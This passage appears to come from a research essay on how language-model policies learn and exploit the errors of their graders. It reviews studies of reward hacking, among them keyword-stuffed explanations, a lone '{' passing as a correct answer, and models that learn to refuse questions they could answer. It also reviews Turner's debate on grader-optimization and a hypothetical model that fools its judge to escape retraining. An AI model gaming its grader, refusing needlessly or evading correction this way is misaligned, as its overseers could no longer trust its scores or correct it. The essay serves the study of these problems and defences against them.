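Training uses the actual grader's scores, so it tends to reinforce reasoning that starts from a correct belief about the grader. If a policy adds jokes to its patches because it wrongly believes the judge favours them, those patches score no better than the others, or worse, and the habit fades. The policy doesn't remember earlier episodes, so training corrects it only by changing its weights.

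Reward can't correct a belief that stops the policy from trying something. A policy that wrongly believes its judge detects copied code will not copy any, so it will never find out that the judge misses it.

A system corrects its beliefs about the grader faster when it can see scores while it works. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote another model's prompt to raise the score from a language-model judge. The optimizer detected that the judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and it changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them. The scores went up, but the explanations became no more informative.

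Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs to find out how much reward alone teaches a policy about its grader. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

One of their graders used an arbitrary rule with no pattern to accept 35% of all possible wrong answers. After the models were trained, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, which is what chance would give. The models had memorised the grader's individual errors and learned nothing that helped them on new questions.

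Errors that followed a pattern did carry over to questions outside the training set. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The training questions included only 12 such capitals that the Llama model got right. The researchers set a grader's verdicts on those 12 by hand and kept it as lenient as the answer key on all other questions. After training, the model said "I don't know" to questions about 5% of the former-state capitals it had known but not trained on when the grader accepted all 12, compared with 90% when the grader rejected them all.

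The models also learned a cruder rule than the judge's. One judge rejected 84% of the Llama model's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama model trained with that judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. Depending on the judge used in training, the Llama model refused to name between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted. Each of those refusals would have earned half the reward of an answer.

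Nothing suggests that these models reasoned about their judges, and the runs were short, so longer training might give a policy a more detailed picture of its judge's errors. But the results do suggest that a policy can't predict errors that follow no pattern, though it can learn through reward those that recur across a kind of question or depend on the form of an answer. For example, training with a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

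### Judges from the same family

A policy may be able to predict its judge without any feedback if the two are closely related. It can assess whether its own draft is convincing and use that assessment as its prediction. Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, so they may well make the same mistakes.

Judges favour responses from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments in which judges from four open model families compared pairs of responses. It tested whether a family's responses got more support from a judge of that family than from the other judges. They did in all four families, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The study used this comparison because the more obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, mostly tracked which family wrote better responses.

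Familiarity seems to explain much of the family effect. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability in text from their own family as in text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The effect is modest compared with other flaws in the same judges. For example, they changed their verdict in 55% of cases when the two responses swapped places.

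*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges had a similar bias towards models trained on their own output or that of a related model. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had generated the training data, 8.9% when the judge and the generator came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series of one family.

These results show that judges favour familiar text, but a policy can benefit from that bias without being able to predict its judge.

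*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested more directly whether related judges are easier to fool. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and then trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Other judges then graded the model's wrong answers from before and after training.

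| Judge | Relation to the policy | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Same model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same family | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | Same family | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Other family | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Other family | 48% | 57% |

Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 20 to 26 points among the Qwen judges and by 9 to 15 among the others. This gap may overstate the effect of model family, because the Gemma judge had less room to rise. Its rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 24% to 8%, a larger proportional drop than the biggest Qwen judge's. Only the Llama judge was clearly more robust than the Qwen judges. The policy answered without reasoning about the judge, so it learned these errors through training alone, as the policies of Zhao and colleagues learned their empty openers.

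Closely related models can also have quite different weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues tested a judge fine-tuned from a DeepSeek model. The judge accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, whereas the DeepSeek model accepted it on 13%. If the DeepSeek model had used its own verdicts to predict the judge's, it would have badly underestimated how often this exploit works.

A policy can thus probably predict its judge better when the two are related, though nobody has measured how much better. Unrelated judges may not be much harder to predict, because all judges make many of the same errors. Yue and Vance compared four judges from different developers and found that when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too.

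### Turner's case against grader-optimization

If policies can learn their graders' errors, it matters whether they want to exploit them. Turner addressed this in several essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. The essays criticized *grader-optimization*, an agent design in which the grader's output is the main or only thing the agent tries to raise. Planning alone doesn't make someone a grader-optimizer. A person who thinks of a few outings and picks the one that sounds most fun wants to have fun, whereas a grader-optimizer would want only to find the outing with the highest fun rating.

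Turner illustrates the difference with two imaginary children. The first cares about working hard at school, and the second about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother's ratings rise slightly when he is near a gym teacher she has a crush on, so he spends time there. Eventually he works out that meaningless scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million, while a day of hard work gets 8 or 9. The first child has no reason to look for such scribbles, because making them isn't hard work.

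The general argument is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and any grader people can build will badly overrate some of them. If an agent cares only about the rating and can find an overrated plan, it will prefer that plan to an honest one. Its designers would therefore need a grader that is right about every plan the agent could think of. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an agent of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* adds that researchers have failed to specify such a grader even for simple goals, such as making diamonds or duplicating a strawberry. Turner concludes that robust grading itself is the difficulty, since the problem remains when the goal is simple.

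An agent that values diamonds themselves would try to avoid plans that merely trick its judgment, since they produce no diamonds, whereas a grader-optimizer looks for such plans. The agent's values don't have to be exact, either. Turner compares them to a liking for sweets, which is made up of thousands of small tendencies. A person could lose many of these and still like sweets.

However, the scribbles' score of 10 million comes from the child's *model* of his mother, and his real mother might only be puzzled. If the child were a policy in training, her puzzlement would mean a low reward. The optimizer's curse therefore hurts the policy as well as its designers, because a hard search favours both outputs that the grader overrates and outputs whose grade the policy overestimates. Turner's argument applies fully only to a policy that makes few mistakes about the grader.

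### Replies from Shah, Dai and Byrnes

Rohin Shah doubts that instilling values avoids the problem. Values also come from training, which can get them slightly wrong. A child whose mother wanted to teach him hard work might learn to value challenges instead, sign up for ever harder courses and get worse grades. If developers reward an agent for a picture of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, it may learn to want pictures. Turner answers that imperfections matter less in values than in graders. Two people who value slightly different things about school will probably both do well there, while a single plan that its grader wildly overrates is enough to ruin a grader-optimizer. Shah replies that a powerful agent pursuing a slightly wrong value could be just as harmful.

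Shah also thinks a grader needs to withstand only the exploits its particular agent can find. A good grader could examine the finished plan, the agent's reasoning, and even the agent's training history. It could also reject plans that make the agent smarter without making the grader smarter to match.

The two also disagreed about what counts as grader-optimization. Turner had sketched, in code, an agent that values diamonds. It repeatedly modifies a plan and keeps the changes that its own evaluator predicts will yield more diamonds. Shah thought this looked like optimizing a grader. Turner admitted to having no satisfactory general definition, but argued that an agent rewarded for raising a grader's output would come up with different plans from one rewarded for making diamonds. Only the first would think of studying the grader's code.

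Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objected that people don't reliably avoid fooling themselves. They fall for scams, and invent cults and harmful ideologies while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as human society would presumably have to search through at least as many ideas. Dai also worried that an agent that avoids full argmax search would lose to one that uses it. Turner replied that most such ideas spread because somebody was working to make them persuasive, but Dai's examples did persuade him that dangerous thoughts are more common than he had expected. He also thinks an agent that uses argmax search would be less competitive because it wastes effort constantly defending its own judgment against the traps it finds.

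The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that Turner's real objection was to simple graders that never improve and face an enormous range of plans. He also argued that giving an agent values of its own only hides the conflict. If a programmer wants diamonds and the agent's concept of a diamond is slightly different, the agent may believe it has found a brilliant way to make diamonds while the programmer sees it exploiting a loophole. Turner attributed much of this disagreement to unclear writing and added the definition of grader-optimization given above.

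Byrnes's example resembles the account in which o3 wants to "solve the task" by its own idea of what solving means. Such a policy would exploit weak tests without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Whether the defence covers a training grader

In these essays, Turner writes about what a trained agent aims at and does not object to using graders in training. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* compares the function that scores a network in training to a sculptor's chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A flawed grader might still train an agent with good values.

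But an agent's wish not to fool itself doesn't protect an external judge, such as the one that rates the bug-fixing model's patches. If the model wants to fix bugs properly, it has little reason to fool the judge, unless it expects honest work to lead to retraining that would change its values. If it wants high ratings, or wants to get through training unchanged so it can pursue some other goal, fooling the judge helps it. Reflection would make such a model more dangerous, because the model would look for mistakes in its beliefs about the judge and correct them.

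Turner's remark about where plans come from also raises a difficulty here. In reinforcement learning on language models, a policy earns every reward by raising some grader's output. Whether this produces a policy that thinks of studying the grader should depend on what the policy was thinking about when it scored well. The rise in o3's reasoning about graders suggests that at least one model was thinking about more than its tasks.

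In a later exchange, Turner distinguished two standards for a training grader: carefully rewarding whatever the agent actually does, until it is smart enough to steer its own training, and correctly grading everything it could possibly do. Turner considers only the second hopeless. The two standards are far apart for a policy that doesn't think about its grader, but one that does partly chooses what the grader evaluates. If it looks for patches that the grader will misgrade, the grader has to grade those patches correctly. The more accurate the policy's beliefs about the grader, the closer the first standard comes to the second.

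Dai compared the situation to charitable funding, where applicants have an incentive to exploit funders' judgment. Funders respond by making their evaluations harder to fool, and nobody concludes that charitable funding is doomed. Turner agreed that funders should do this because such applicants exist, but said that anyone designing a system from scratch should leave them out. A developer whose policy already tries to predict the judge is in the funders' position, even if another design would have been better.

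### Predicting a grader to learn what people want

Some policies that model their grader pose no threat. Suppose a user reports only that dates display incorrectly. The model infers that the hidden tests probably check time zones, so it handles them and writes a better patch. Predicting the grader helps here because graders are evidence of what their designers wanted, and a vague request may offer little other evidence.

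Shah sees a further advantage in agents that defer to a grader, which is that developers don't have to settle every question of value before training. If they are unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better, the grader can favour plans that help them decide. They can also change the agent's behaviour later by changing what they approve of.

One policy might predict its grader to learn what people want, and another to exploit the grader. The two will behave differently only where the grader is wrong. If both learn that the grader overrates long comments, the first should treat this as a flaw and write comments of a sensible length, while the second should write longer ones.

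The contrastive method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could test this. Two copies of a model would learn that graders give higher scores to a certain coding style. One copy would also learn that the scores reflect what users want, and the other that they result from a bug the developers regret but have not fixed. A policy trying to learn what people want should adopt the style only in the first case, while one that exploits its grader should adopt it in both. Ordinary training scores could not be used to distinguish these two policies, just as they could not be used to distinguish the policy that predicted quality from the one that predicted errors.

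### How robust a grader has to be

If only the weak conclusion is true, a grader has to correctly score the responses an informed policy will try. Developers could adapt the audit proposed by Lyu and colleagues, who used 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one of their training runs, to estimate how often their policy produced each exploit. A developer could take this measurement before and after telling the policy how its grader works, and first fix the exploits that become much more common. Fixing exploits one at a time is feasible if the next one is predictable. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading exploit, their audit correctly predicted which exploit would replace it in three of four runs.

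Such audits cover only exploits someone has thought to list, and small tests of a judge can mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that one judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories its developers had used to tune it, but 52% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

Under the middle conclusion, predictable errors matter more than the total number of errors. Adding judges helps less than one might hope because judges share many errors. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote, and the resulting models still refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Zhou required judges from three families to agree, and they still accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

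Zhou got a much larger improvement by having the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1.2%. When Zhou used this method as the training reward, the problem never developed. Learning what looks convincing is of little use to a policy if the judge has already reached its own answer. The method suits problems with a single answer that the judge can find for itself. It would be harder to apply to the bug-fixing model, since two good patches can look quite different.

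Developers can also keep a separate check out of training, as Zhou did with the correct answers. If the judge's scores rise but the hidden check's results don't, the policy is probably learning the judge's errors. This works only as long as the policy can't predict the hidden check too.

The strong conclusion would require a grader that is right about every possible output. If Turner's 95% is reasonable, developers should not plan on having one. Programs that check formal proofs may come close in mathematics, but no program can check in the same way whether a patch does what a user wanted.

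Zhou shows that, for any judge of right and wrong answers, the pass rate can't exceed the policy's true accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. When the Qwen model wrote out its reasoning, 84% of its answers were correct at the start, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and after training it was about 9. With reasoning suppressed, the limit was 79 points and the gap reached 74. An accurate policy can therefore gain little from exploits, as long as it stays accurate. Under the strong conclusion it might not, because a pass/fail grader gives the same reward for a correct answer as for a wrong one that passes.
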